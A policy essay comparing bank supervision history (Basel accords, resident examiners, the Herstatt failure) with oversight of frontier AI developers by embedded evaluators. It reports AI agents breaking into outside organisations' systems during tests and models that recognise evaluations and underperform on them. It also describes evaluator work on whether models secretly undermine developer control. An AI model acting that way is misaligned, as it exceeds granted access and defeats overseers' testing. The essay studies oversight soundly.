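Basel III's output floor and leverage ratio both limit how much a bank can gain from an optimistic model. Supervisors also run their own tests. In spring 2009 American regulators estimated what the 19 largest banking groups would lose in a severe recession, and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. The Federal Reserve now runs these stress tests regularly with its own models, so it no longer relies on the banks to estimate their losses, though they still supply the data.

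Supervisors have to decide how much to reveal about their stress tests. The Federal Reserve long kept the details of its models private so that banks could not design their balance sheets around them. Banks objected that they could not plan for unpredictable capital requirements, and sued. In 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models.

The other main remedy is to put examiners inside the bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of three federal bank regulators in the United States, keeps teams at the largest banks all year. The examiners attend meetings, read internal reports and question staff, and the agency can order a bank to correct the problems they find.

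Placing examiners inside banks does not always work. In January 2012 a unit of JPMorgan adopted a new value-at-risk model that cut its reported risk overnight from about $132 million to $66 million. The unit later lost more than $6 billion on derivatives. The OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank, but a Senate investigation found that they had not questioned the new model. Examiners can also grow too close to a bank. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review, led by the finance professor David Beim, which found that its supervisors were often too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

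### How large the gap is in AI

Five of the companies that signed the White House Accord develop frontier models. Counting the leading Chinese developers, perhaps ten organisations in the world know from experience how to train one. Their own staff run most of the tests for dangerous capabilities and decide whether the results require extra safeguards.

A few outside evaluators, mostly nonprofits, also test these models. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two people from METR and one from another nonprofit investigated. They spent six days at OpenAI in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability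 than human researchers".

Public bodies are small by the standards of bank supervision.

| Body | Size |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About 100 staff and £360 million of government funding |
| American centre at the Commerce Department | About $10 million due for 2026 |
| European AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them working on law and policy |
| OCC (banking, for comparison) | About 3,500 staff in 2024, paid from fees that banks must pay |

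The British institute's access to models depends on goodwill, and it temporarily lost access to new American ones in the autumn. A legal duty to submit models would help only if the tester could keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about a proposed American framework that would require the Commerce Department's centre to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on the centre's staff and tools.

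AI evaluators also face a problem that bank examiners don't. Some frontier models recognise tests and can underperform on them, according to research that Mehta cites, whereas a loan doesn't perform differently because an examiner is reviewing it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models' awareness of testing and oversight affects their behaviour.

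### Evaluators inside the companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei cited banking as a precedent and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not others followed. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access.

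The companies and evaluators then had to settle who would control the findings. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication, according to unnamed sources in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

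On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had started work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wrote that it aimed to close the gap between what it and its evaluators understand about its systems. Six METR employees have office space and company computers, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is at that level.

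OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Transluce has six weeks to review the company's own tests for problems such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

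The terms differ a good deal from those of a bank examiner.

| | Resident examiner at a large American bank | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | A government agency | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| How long | Permanent, though the chief examiner changes | Ongoing, under Anthropic's pledge | Four months |
| What they can see | Nearly all records and staff | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and staff whom OpenAI has approved |
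| What they can publish | Almost nothing about a named bank | Their findings, with narrow redactions that they can publicly question | Two reports, with redactions that they can explain |
| What they can order | Corrections | Nothing | Nothing |

Apollo generally can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (HeadTopics, 2026), a repost of an NPR report, quotes another safety researcher who pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded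 evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed (Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report). Either way, evaluators will learn less if staff are afraid to speak to them. American law protects bank employees who report possible violations to a regulator, but METR and Apollo are not regulators.

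Evaluators' financial ties to the companies are another weakness. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asked companies to use evaluators with no other significant commercial business with them. The same day, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, or about $200 million a year, which is 20 times what the American centre was due to receive for 2026.

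Anthropic acknowledged that the field has no settled funding system and no agreed standards for access or reporting. Developers and their chosen evaluators are writing the first working rules. Going by Lall's argument about Basel II, a public regulator that arrives later may find it hard to change more than the details.

### Hughes's case for public examiners

Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, agrees with Amodei that banking is the right model but wants the examiners to work for the government. Each frontier developer would have a resident team of examiners from the early stages of a model's design. A new regulator, perhaps called the Office of AI Supervision, would write and enforce binding rules. Hughes wants Congress to start with model safety alone, because he thinks attempts to regulate social media failed by taking on too many problems at once.

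His version of a stress test would check whether people can regain control of an AI system that has taken over part of a power grid or a payment network. The developer would have to show that its staff could override the system or shut it down in a scenario they had not seen. Examiners could watch the staff attempt this, because it would test whether an emergency procedure works, not whether a bank has enough capital for a recession. The examiners would still need to build a realistic simulation without endangering a real grid.

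Hughes admits that bank examiners have sometimes failed to act on risks they found, and that the firms they supervise can pressure them. The OCC lets chief examiners stay up to five years, but he would rotate those at AI companies every three because AI changes quickly. Shorter terms reduce the risk of capture, but each new examiner spends part of the term learning how the company works, and few people are qualified to do the job.

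Hughes criticises the proposed Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill that would require the largest AI companies to hire federally certified evaluators for continuous safety reviews. He fears the same conflict of interest that existed before 2008, when issuers of mortgage securities paid the credit-rating agencies that rated those securities. Certification would help a little, since a regulator could remove an evaluator that was too lenient. Requiring the companies to pay a fee to the regulator, as banks do, would address the conflict more directly.

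Amodei now also wants a law on frontier AI, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for it.

### Where the gap is wider, and where it may be narrower

Bank supervisors began with more to work from than AI evaluators, including legal access to the banks' books and decades of records on how often loans went bad. A bank's modellers could explain how their formula produced its answer. AI developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic intended its models to break into other organisations' systems. Even an evaluator who learned everything the company knew would therefore lack much of what a regulator needs. A bank examiner can spend years learning about mortgages, but AI changes faster, and an evaluator's knowledge of one model may be out of date within months.

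In other respects AI evaluators could have an easier job than bank supervisors. An evaluator with access to a model can copy it and run the same test thousands of times with small changes, whereas a supervisor cannot rerun 2008 with different loans. The evaluator can also compare versions saved at different points in training to see when an unwanted behavior appeared. Behn and his colleagues needed years of default records to catch the German banks, but an evaluator might need only weeks to expose a developer's false claim about how its model behaves. This advantage shrinks if the model can detect that it is being tested.

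Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators verify or disprove developers' specific safety claims. One claim in Apollo's OpenAI pilot is that models have not tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use. Outsiders can search the records for counterexamples, much as bank supervisors count the days on which a trading model was wrong.

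The United States also has only a handful of frontier developers, compared with more than 4,000 banks, so a few hundred skilled examiners could be enough to put a full-time team at each developer. And METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, while an OCC examiner's report on a bank stays confidential.

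## Crises as triggers for new rules

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators desks only after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In bank regulation, the Basel Committee, its first capital accord, the Financial Stability Forum, the FSB and Basel III also followed failures that had cost banks or governments money, though Basel II did not. The first of those failures, at a German bank in 1974, shows why national supervisors decided they needed to work together.

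### Herstatt, hour by hour

Bankhaus Herstatt, in Cologne, was only the 35th-largest bank in West Germany, but it traded foreign currencies on a large scale. It bet wrong on the dollar and lost about 470 million marks, more than ten times its capital.

In 1974, each side of a currency trade was paid in that currency's home country. Suppose a London bank agreed on Monday 24 June to sell Herstatt 25 million marks for 10 million dollars, with both payments due two days later, as was the convention. The marks moved through the German payment system on Wednesday morning, but the dollars had to move through New York, where the working day began hours later. In between, the London bank had paid the marks but not received the dollars.

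| West Germany | New York | Wednesday 26 June 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Before dawn | Herstatt's trading partners pay it marks and can't take them back |
| 15:30 | 10:30 | The German supervisor closes Herstatt, when American markets have only just opened |
| Evening | Afternoon | Chase Manhattan, which handles Herstatt's dollars, has stopped all payments from its account, and other banks start holding back their own |
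| Night | Evening | New York bankers try to find out who owes what |

A 2% move in the exchange rate would have lost the London bank $200,000, but Herstatt's closure put the whole $10 million at risk, because the bank could now only claim the money from a bankrupt firm. Galati (2002), in *Settlement risk in foreign exchange markets and CLS Bank*, gives an estimate of $200 million for the trades Herstatt still had to settle. Walter Wriston, who ran Citibank, recalled in *Dumb Networks and Smart Capital* (2007) that the main dollar payment network stopped. He also recalled that a Citibank officer took the papers for one payment to Herstatt's Frankfurt office by hand and found it deserted, because the staff had gone to watch the World Cup.

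The trouble spread to banks that Herstatt owed nothing. A bank in New York normally paid others with money it expected to receive the same day. Once it doubted that the money would come, it held back its own payments, and the banks expecting those payments did the same. On two or three of the following days, clearing ran until one in the morning. The amount moving through the clearing network fell by an estimated 60% over three days.

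On 1 July the New York Clearing House, the bankers' association that ran the network, let banks recall a payment until the next morning. Payments resumed, and banks recalled only two or three a day. But a London bank that received dollars on Monday now couldn't be sure until Tuesday that it owned them. Norman (2015), in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt*, found the resulting complaints in the Bank of England's files. Borrowing money for six months now took the merchant bank Schroders half a day instead of five minutes. Another bank could get no currency quotations in Switzerland. The chairman of the London clearing banks asked New York to withdraw the rule on 16 July, and the Dutch bankers' association asked it to reconsider a week later.

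Wriston wrote that the Clearing House handled the crisis without any government agency. That fairly describes the repair in New York, although he was defending his own institution (and remembered the date as Friday 28 June). But a government agency had started the trouble by closing the bank when it did, and the Bank of England was soon letting British banks know, "delicately", that it might help them. The end of the German banking day was a sensible time for the German supervisor to close a bank, but nobody was responsible for considering what time it was in New York.

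### A committee in eight months, a repair in 28 years

The central bank governors decided in September 1974 to set up the Basel Committee and gave it a mandate in December, and it first met in February 1975. Goodhart (2011) writes in *External and foreign exchange issues* that their main concerns were the failure of Herstatt and the turmoil in currency markets. The early-warning system they asked for shrank to an "informal sharing of gossip", according to The Conversation's *Banking's future depends on learning lessons from the past*.

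The committee worked instead on who should supervise a bank's foreign offices. European supervisors had been discussing such questions since 1972 in the Groupe de Contact, their informal club. Amrein (2024) notes in *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* that some officials sat on two or three of the groups involved. The crisis persuaded governors to create the committee, but much of its early agenda came from work already under way.

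The delay between the two payments in a currency trade persisted. Central banks began to study payment systems only in the early 1980s. When they surveyed about 80 banks in the 1990s, they found that a bank could still wait days for the currency it had bought, and that the amount at risk with a single trading partner could exceed the bank's capital. *Settlement Risk in Foreign Exchange Transactions* (BIS, 1996) reported that many of the banks doubted the problem was worth spending much money on. It suggested that this was partly because a bank might assume no government would dare to close a major currency dealer in the middle of the day.

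In September 2002, almost 30 years after Herstatt failed (Schenk 2024, *Moving Money*), a group of large banks opened CLS Bank. Both sides of a currency trade pay into CLS, which exchanges the two currencies at the same moment. If one side fails to pay, the other generally keeps its money. Banks can still hold back other payments when they distrust one another, as Norman shows they did in Britain in October 2008, just before the government rescued the Royal Bank of Scotland.

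### How long each crisis took to produce a rule

| Event | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Herstatt fails, June 1974 | First meeting of the Basel Committee, February 1975 | 8 months |
| Mexico runs out of money, August 1982 | Governors approve Basel I, July 1988 | Almost 6 years |
| Thailand devalues its currency, July 1997 | First meeting of the Financial Stability Forum, April 1999 | 21 months |
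| Lehman Brothers fails, September 2008 | FSB replaces the Forum, April 2009 | 7 months |
| Lehman Brothers fails, September 2008 | Committee issues Basel III, December 2010 | 27 months |

Officials created a new forum within two years of each crisis, but rules that cost banks money took longer. Basel I is the clearest example. In 1984, while the debt crisis was still serious, Paul Volcker of the Federal Reserve suggested to the governors that banks hold capital worth at least 5% of their assets, and they refused. The accord came only after the United States and Britain had agreed on a rule of their own.

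Amrein also records that suggestions within the committee fell from a 10% capital ratio in 1985 to 9% in 1987, before the members settled on 8%. Fading memory of the crisis may explain the decline. Goodhart offers the simpler explanation that most banks already had ratios between 7 and 10%, so 8% was a natural choice.

The Asian crisis led to an international response of this kind only after it had spread. On 3 October 1998, the G7 finance ministers asked Hans Tietmeyer, the president of Germany's central bank, for proposals. This was 15 months after Thailand's devaluation but only weeks after Russia had defaulted and an American hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management, had needed a rescue. His report, *International Cooperation and Coordination in the Area of Financial Market Supervision* (Tietmeyer, 1999), came four months later and found that several bodies each watched part of the financial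 system but none had enough information to judge the whole.

"Sweeping institutional changes are not needed," he wrote, and he proposed a forum that would meet about twice a year with a small secretariat. At first, only G7 countries would send national officials, so Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea, which the crisis had badly damaged, had no seats. The Independent reported that the ministers who approved the plan in Bonn were making little progress on the larger reforms they had discussed.

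The crises that led to capital rules threatened the biggest countries' banks. American banks faced ruin in 1982, and in 2008 the American, British and German governments all rescued banks. The Asian crisis is weaker evidence that disasters bring strict rules, because the countries that wrote international standards suffered much less, although it was a disaster for millions of people elsewhere.

### What officials can do after a crisis

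Visible losses give politicians a reason to spend time on a dull subject, as the debt crisis did for Congress in 1983.

Officials also need to agree on the cause, at least among themselves. After 2008 the Basel Committee concluded that banks had borrowed too much and held too little cash, so it raised capital requirements and introduced liquidity rules. Roberta Romano's rival explanation, that common rules had pushed banks everywhere into the same assets, had less influence on the new rules. A shared diagnosis is enough for action even if it is incomplete. In 1974 the central bank governors quickly set up a new committee, but it did not address the payment problem.

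A crisis also weakens the industry's resistance to new rules. In the 1990s, banks that felt safe saw little reason to spend money on reducing the risk that Herstatt had exposed. In October 2008, the British finance minister asked the chairman of the Royal Bank of Scotland how long the bank could keep going, and he answered, "A couple of hours, maybe." A bank that close to failure can do little to fight a stricter rule, and for some time afterwards its lobbyists have to explain why taxpayers should trust it.

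Finally, crises create deadlines. The ministers who commissioned Tietmeyer asked him to report "expeditiously". In 2010 the heads of supervision announced the main Basel III ratios two months before the G20 summit in Seoul. The committee finished the parts it had deferred only in 2017, and many members have yet to apply them all. Since both stages involved the same committee and the same crisis, the contrast suggests that speed depends a good deal on how fresh the memory of the crisis is.

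### Basel II, a rule without a collapse

The Basel Committee proposed Basel II in June 1999 and published it in June 2004, after consulting banks extensively. It was responding to the ways banks had found around the first accord and to large banks' requests to use their own risk models, not to a banking collapse. A 2005 trial calculation in the United States suggested that capital requirements would fall.

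Basel III took less than half as long as Basel II and raised requirements. The comparison supports the view that without a crisis, banks have more influence and rules are looser. But a crisis isn't necessary for a rule, since more than a hundred countries and territories eventually adopted or planned to adopt some version of Basel II.

But Basel II also had to replace a short table with a system of formulas and approvals, while Basel III could amend an existing text. One could also argue that Basel II was itself a product of crisis, since Japan had a severe banking crisis in the late 1990s and the 1999 proposal came out two months after the first meeting of the Financial Stability Forum.

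Mourlon-Druol's *Banking Union in Historical Perspective* shows that the European Commission's first plan for common bank regulation, in the 1960s and early 1970s, was not a response to a crisis. The Commission's 1972 draft would have covered almost everything about banks, including solvency and liquidity. Britain, which supervised its banks informally, then joined the Community, and the directive that governments adopted in 1977 required little more than a licensing procedure and "adequate" capital. The Commission's plan was more ambitious than the Basel Committee's work but less successful, and even Herstatt's failure midway through the negotiations did not save it.

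Crises have led to new rules just as unevenly within individual countries. Switzerland introduced minimum capital ratios in the 1930s because of the Great Depression. The United States had a far worse banking crisis in that decade but, by Amrein's account, did not write capital requirements into law until the 1980s. Britain had no solvency crisis in the 1930s, and its officials barely discussed bank capital until a crisis among smaller lenders in 1973–74.

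Four international crises and one or two comparison cases are too few to separate the effect of a crisis from the effects of American pressure, existing drafts and the people in charge. Historians also tend to start from a rule and look backwards for its cause, so they overlook crises that produced no rule. The most defensible reading is that a crisis makes a strict rule more likely and quicker to arrive when someone has already done the technical work and a powerful country wants the rule.

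### The AI incidents of 2026

A 2023 study of Basel as a model for AI predicted that an AI standard would do worse than Basel unless there were many early warnings that people survived. In the three years since, there have been several such warnings.

In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. A UN scientific panel called the breach "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI. Anthropic disclosed that its systems had reached outside organisations during tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that these incidents all happened before the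 systems reached customers.

Detection was poor. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen 2026), an opinion article hostile to the companies, reports that OpenAI agents also got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers at Transluce found the intrusions, which OpenAI hadn't noticed. The Medicare breach took place in June. OpenAI learned of it in August, told the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox, and days later left it off a list of incidents it published. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* adds that some of the organisations that AI models broke into never noticed.

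The responses came quickly and were mostly voluntary. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September. Outside evaluators investigated the Hugging Face attack, an Australian government review examined the Medicare attack, and a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law. The White House Accord followed on 29 September.

On 9 November seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a text in an initiative led by French president Emmanuel Macron. They promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. Non-sensitive results of safety evaluations would go into a public directory. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister backed more technical cooperation but stressed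 that countries could monitor models in different ways. Britain said it would press for international standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

The UN General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December to build support for a conference in May 2027. By early December there was no sign of a binding international rule for AI developers.

Bank supervisors had moved sooner. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. Supervisors already had authority over the banks, though not over the AI developers.

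### How these compare with Herstatt

| | Herstatt, 1974 | AI incidents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Some $620 million for banks from New York to Singapore, by a later estimate, and days of disrupted payments | Intrusions with little reported financial loss; in Australia, no access to sensitive personal data |
| When outsiders knew | The same day | Sometimes weeks or months later |
| Who was responsible | One bank, which the authorities had closed | A known developer in each case, but with unsettled legal liability |
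| Agreement about the cause | High on the currency losses and the timing of payments | Low |

The loss figure for Herstatt comes from American Banker's *‘Icon of Systemic Risk’ Haunts Industry Decades After Demise* (2011). It is higher than Galati's $200 million, which covers only trades that were due for settlement. Both sums were small for the international banking system. Officials in 1974 were alarmed because solvent banks had stopped paying one another. Nothing similar happened in 2026, when hospitals, payment networks and power companies carried on as usual.

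Investigators did trace the agents to their developers, so attribution is easier than sceptics of AI regulation sometimes suggest. Herstatt's creditors knew which court to go to, but it is less clear who should pay for what AI agents do. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini 2026) argues that essential gaps in legal liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models.

Disagreement about the cause is probably the most important difference, because each explanation calls for a different rule and perhaps a different regulator. Someone who blames careless test security will ask for rules on the passwords, tools and network connections that developers give to agents. The UN panel's warning about losing control supports limits on the models. A third explanation is poor management. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned months earlier about weak monitoring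 during tests and were told that testing had to keep up with the release schedule.

This need not prevent governments from creating a committee, because the central bank governors set one up in 1974 before anyone had decided what it should do about payments. It is also too early to conclude that the incidents have failed to lead to one. The Basel Committee had not yet met five months after Herstatt failed. It first met about eight months after the failure, and the same point after the Hugging Face breach will be March 2027.

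In the meantime, the companies may write the first rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a standards body that would define how developers report incidents, and they hope to launch it by early 2027. The New York Clearing House also repaired its own system within days, but its rule suited New York. It left banks in London and Amsterdam uncertain, and they could only send telegrams. An incident-reporting rule that suits the developers could mean that other organisations find out about incidents late, as the Australian government did in 2026.

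### Near misses

Herstatt's collapse supports the idea that a near miss can trigger new rules just as a crisis can. Banks' losses were small and markets soon recovered, but supervisors still meet because of the collapse. On this view, governments that want common AI rules can use the events of 2026 in the same way, without waiting for a fatal accident.

The later history of settlement risk is less encouraging. The failures of the securities firm Drexel Burnham Lambert in 1990 and the banks BCCI in 1991 and Barings in 1995 each exposed a version of the same weakness, as did a coup attempt in Moscow that disrupted payments in 1991. Central banks did not agree on a strategy until 1996, and even then they relied on banks to build the solution. A near miss also lets people argue that the existing protections worked. After the incidents of 2026, President Trump endorsed self-regulation, praising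 the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Those incidents therefore served as warnings but did little to weaken the industry's position.

Sanger points out that nearly all the discoveries came after the fact. Other developers and governments can't learn from a near miss they don't hear about, so its value depends heavily on who has to report what.

### A first catastrophe that comes too late

Banking rules improved by trial and error, which works only if people survive the errors. After 2008, governments could replace lost capital, central banks could lend, and the Basel Committee could rewrite its standard. A released model that helped someone start a pandemic, or a system that people could no longer shut down, might not leave a comparable chance to recover and revise the rules. If so, it would be reckless to wait for an AI crisis comparable to the collapse of Lehman Brothers before making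 policy.

This argument depends on near misses. If a serious but survivable incident were 20 times as likely in any year as an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of the catastrophe coming first would be 1 in 21, or about 5%. But an incident helps only if it leads to an effective rule.

| Share of serious incidents that lead to an effective rule | Chance that the catastrophe comes before the rule |
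|---|---|
| All | 5% |
| A quarter | 17% |
| One in 20 | 50% |

The example uses invented numbers and constant risks, although more capable models could make a catastrophe more likely each year. In it, what governments do with each warning matters at least as much as the number of warnings.

The argument has weaknesses. Nobody knows the ratio of survivable incidents to catastrophes, and the agents' escapes during tests suggest that AI may produce more small warnings than banking did. Rules written before anyone has seen a failure may also address the wrong danger. People can use the possibility of an unrecoverable disaster to justify almost any restriction, so regulators need other grounds for deciding which ones are worthwhile.

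Governments do not have to wait for a disaster, however, and some have not. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, before any of these incidents. In June 2026, the month before the Hugging Face breach, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models after a report that someone could bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The government was able to act on a suspicion, although Biometric Update notes that the order raised questions about the evidence and how anyone could review it.

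Federico Fusco, a researcher at Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia, argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the danger before any crime or reportable incident occurs. He therefore proposes that developers notify a regulator in confidence, assess and reduce the risks, and limit who can use the most dangerous abilities. These duties would apply where a model's serious hacking ability is combined with foreseeable exposure, and he rejects a general licensing system. His proposal would give officials something to act on before the first large loss. Bank supervisors had that in 1982, when their own figures showed capital falling, but they took six years to turn it into a common rule.

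## What low public attention gained and cost

Between crises, hardly anyone outside banking follows capital rules. Officials can then negotiate without much interference from politicians, but banks can also lobby those officials with little opposition.

### Culpepper's argument

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper explained how low public attention affects the balance of power in his book about who controls large companies in Europe and Japan, *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). His argument has four premises.

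1. Some issues matter little to the average voter compared with other issues, so a politician who takes one up gains few votes.
2. The same issues can matter a great deal to company managers, who pay lobbyists to follow every draft.
3. Managers know more about the subject than legislators and reporters do, and legislators and reporters tend to defer to them.
4. The managers' opponents, such as politicians who want freer markets or investors who want more say, lack these advantages.

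Organised business therefore usually gets the rule it wants when the public isn't watching. *Quiet politics* (2011), a blog post on Culpepper's book, quotes his description of lobbying capacity and deference to expertise as the managers' "weapons of choice". The book's final chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2012), concludes that business power "goes down as political salience goes up".

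Suppose a rule costs eight banks $1 billion each per year and saves 100 million households $100 each by making bank rescues rarer. The households gain $10 billion and the banks lose $8 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each bank has enough at stake to pay a team of lawyers to fight the rule, while no household has enough at stake to hire a lobbyist to defend it.

Some evidence comes from outside banking. American Affairs describes a study by Mark Smith of well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the biggest spenders on lobbying, had taken a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Companies act together mainly on issues that voters also notice, which gives politicians a reason to resist the companies.

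Companies have less power in quiet politics when they disagree with one another, because officials then have to choose between them. Campaigners, politicians or companies can also make the public care about a subject it used to ignore.

### Basel II and Basel III

As Culpepper's argument predicts, the big banks did well out of Basel II, which the committee wrote between 1999 and 2004 with little public attention. They won the right to estimate their own risks, and the 2005 trial calculation showed a large fall in the capital they would have to hold. *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, an introduction to later research on Culpepper's idea, stresses that governments need companies' expertise to understand complex subjects, and bank supervisors certainly needed it for risk models. But the studies of regulatory capture found that the committee also refused some of the banks' main requests,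 so low public attention does not guarantee that business wins every argument.

Voters were angry when the committee wrote Basel III and, as expected, the rules were stricter than before. The minimum requirement for capital from ordinary shares and retained profits more than doubled. Public attention then faded, and the committee became more accommodating. In January 2013 it accepted a wider range of assets under the 30-day liquidity rule and gave banks until 2019 to meet it in full. In 2016 the governors and heads of supervision told the committee to finish the remaining reforms without significantly raising overall capital requirements.

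The sequence fits Culpepper's argument but doesn't prove it. In 2010 the banks were also weak and discredited, and supervisors had just watched their old rules fail, so capital requirements would probably have risen even if voters had paid less attention. Public anger was mostly about rescues and bonuses. Few voters had a view on how much capital banks should hold as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, and politicians who wanted to look tough left that number to the committee.

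### Football viewers and risk weights

The United States' attempt to complete Basel III is a better test, because public attention to it rose sharply within a few months. On 27 July 2023 the three federal banking agencies proposed rules for banks with at least $100 billion of assets. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposed rules to strengthen capital requirements* (2023) estimated that required capital, counting only ordinary shares and retained profits, would rise by 16% overall. Banks would start phasing in the rules in July 2025 and comply fully by July 2028.

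The proposal went further than the international standard. Jones Day's *Federal Banking Agencies Propose Increased Capital Requirements for Large Banks* (2023), a law firm's commentary, complained that the agencies had "gold-plated" Basel and rejected any aim of keeping total capital unchanged. Silicon Valley Bank had failed four months earlier, and the agencies wanted to apply more of the capital rules to banks of its size. These banks would have to count unrealised gains and losses on certain securities in their capital, so a fall in the value of those securities would reduce a bank's reported capital even if it had not sold them.

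The banks took the argument to the public, which was unusual. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group in Washington, ran a campaign called "Stop Basel Endgame". In November an advertisement aired during Sunday Night Football to nearly 20 million viewers. It showed worried-looking people at work and in shops, and said that "unnecessary capital rules" would raise the price of everything viewers bought. According to American Banker's *Banks' fight against capital rules reaches Sunday Night Football*, the advertisement came from Center Forward, a non-profit group that is not required to name its donors and declined to do so. Aaron Klein, a former Treasury official who saw it, said he had never seen anyone pay to reach ordinary football viewers about a technical rule from Basel.

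The publicity brought in people who don't normally write to bank regulators. Several civil-rights groups, including the Pittsburgh branch of the NAACP, feared that banks would lend less to poorer customers, while dozens of finance scholars supported the proposal (American Banker's *Walls are closing in on the Basel capital reforms*). JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told Congress that a rule meant to reduce risk would increase it, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Banks Are Worried About the Basel III Endgame*. Supporters had no football advertisement of their own, but Dennis Kelleher, who runs the advocacy group Better Markets, called the industry's attack "baseless" (National Mortgage News).

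On 10 September 2024 Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve official in charge of the proposal, scaled it back. In *The Next Steps on Capital*, Barr (2024) said that capital protects lending in bad times "but capital has costs too". His revised plan would have raised big banks' requirements by 9%. Schroeder, in *Fed's Barr unveils sweeping bank capital plan changes after pushback, delays*, reported that the industry had threatened to sue. For banks with $100–250 billion of assets, Barr dropped every change except the requirement to count unrealised gains and losses (Orrick's *Fed’s Barr speaks on changes to Basel III and liquidity requirements* (2024)).

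The agencies never formally proposed that version. Donald Trump won the election in November, and Michelle Bowman, who had voted against the 2023 proposal as a Federal Reserve governor, took over Barr's role. In March 2026 the agencies published new proposals.

| Plan | Estimated change in required capital |
|---|---|
| Proposal of July 2023 | +16% for all the banks it covered, +19% for the eight largest |
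| Barr's plan of September 2024 | +9% for the largest banks |
| Basel proposal of March 2026, taken alone | +1.6% for the largest banks |
| The same proposal with changes to the surcharge and stress tests | −4.8% for the largest banks |

If one of the eight largest banks started with a capital requirement of $100 billion, the first plan would have raised it to about $119 billion, and the last would cut it to about $95 billion. The comparison is approximate because the estimates don't all use the same banks or starting date, but the direction is clear.

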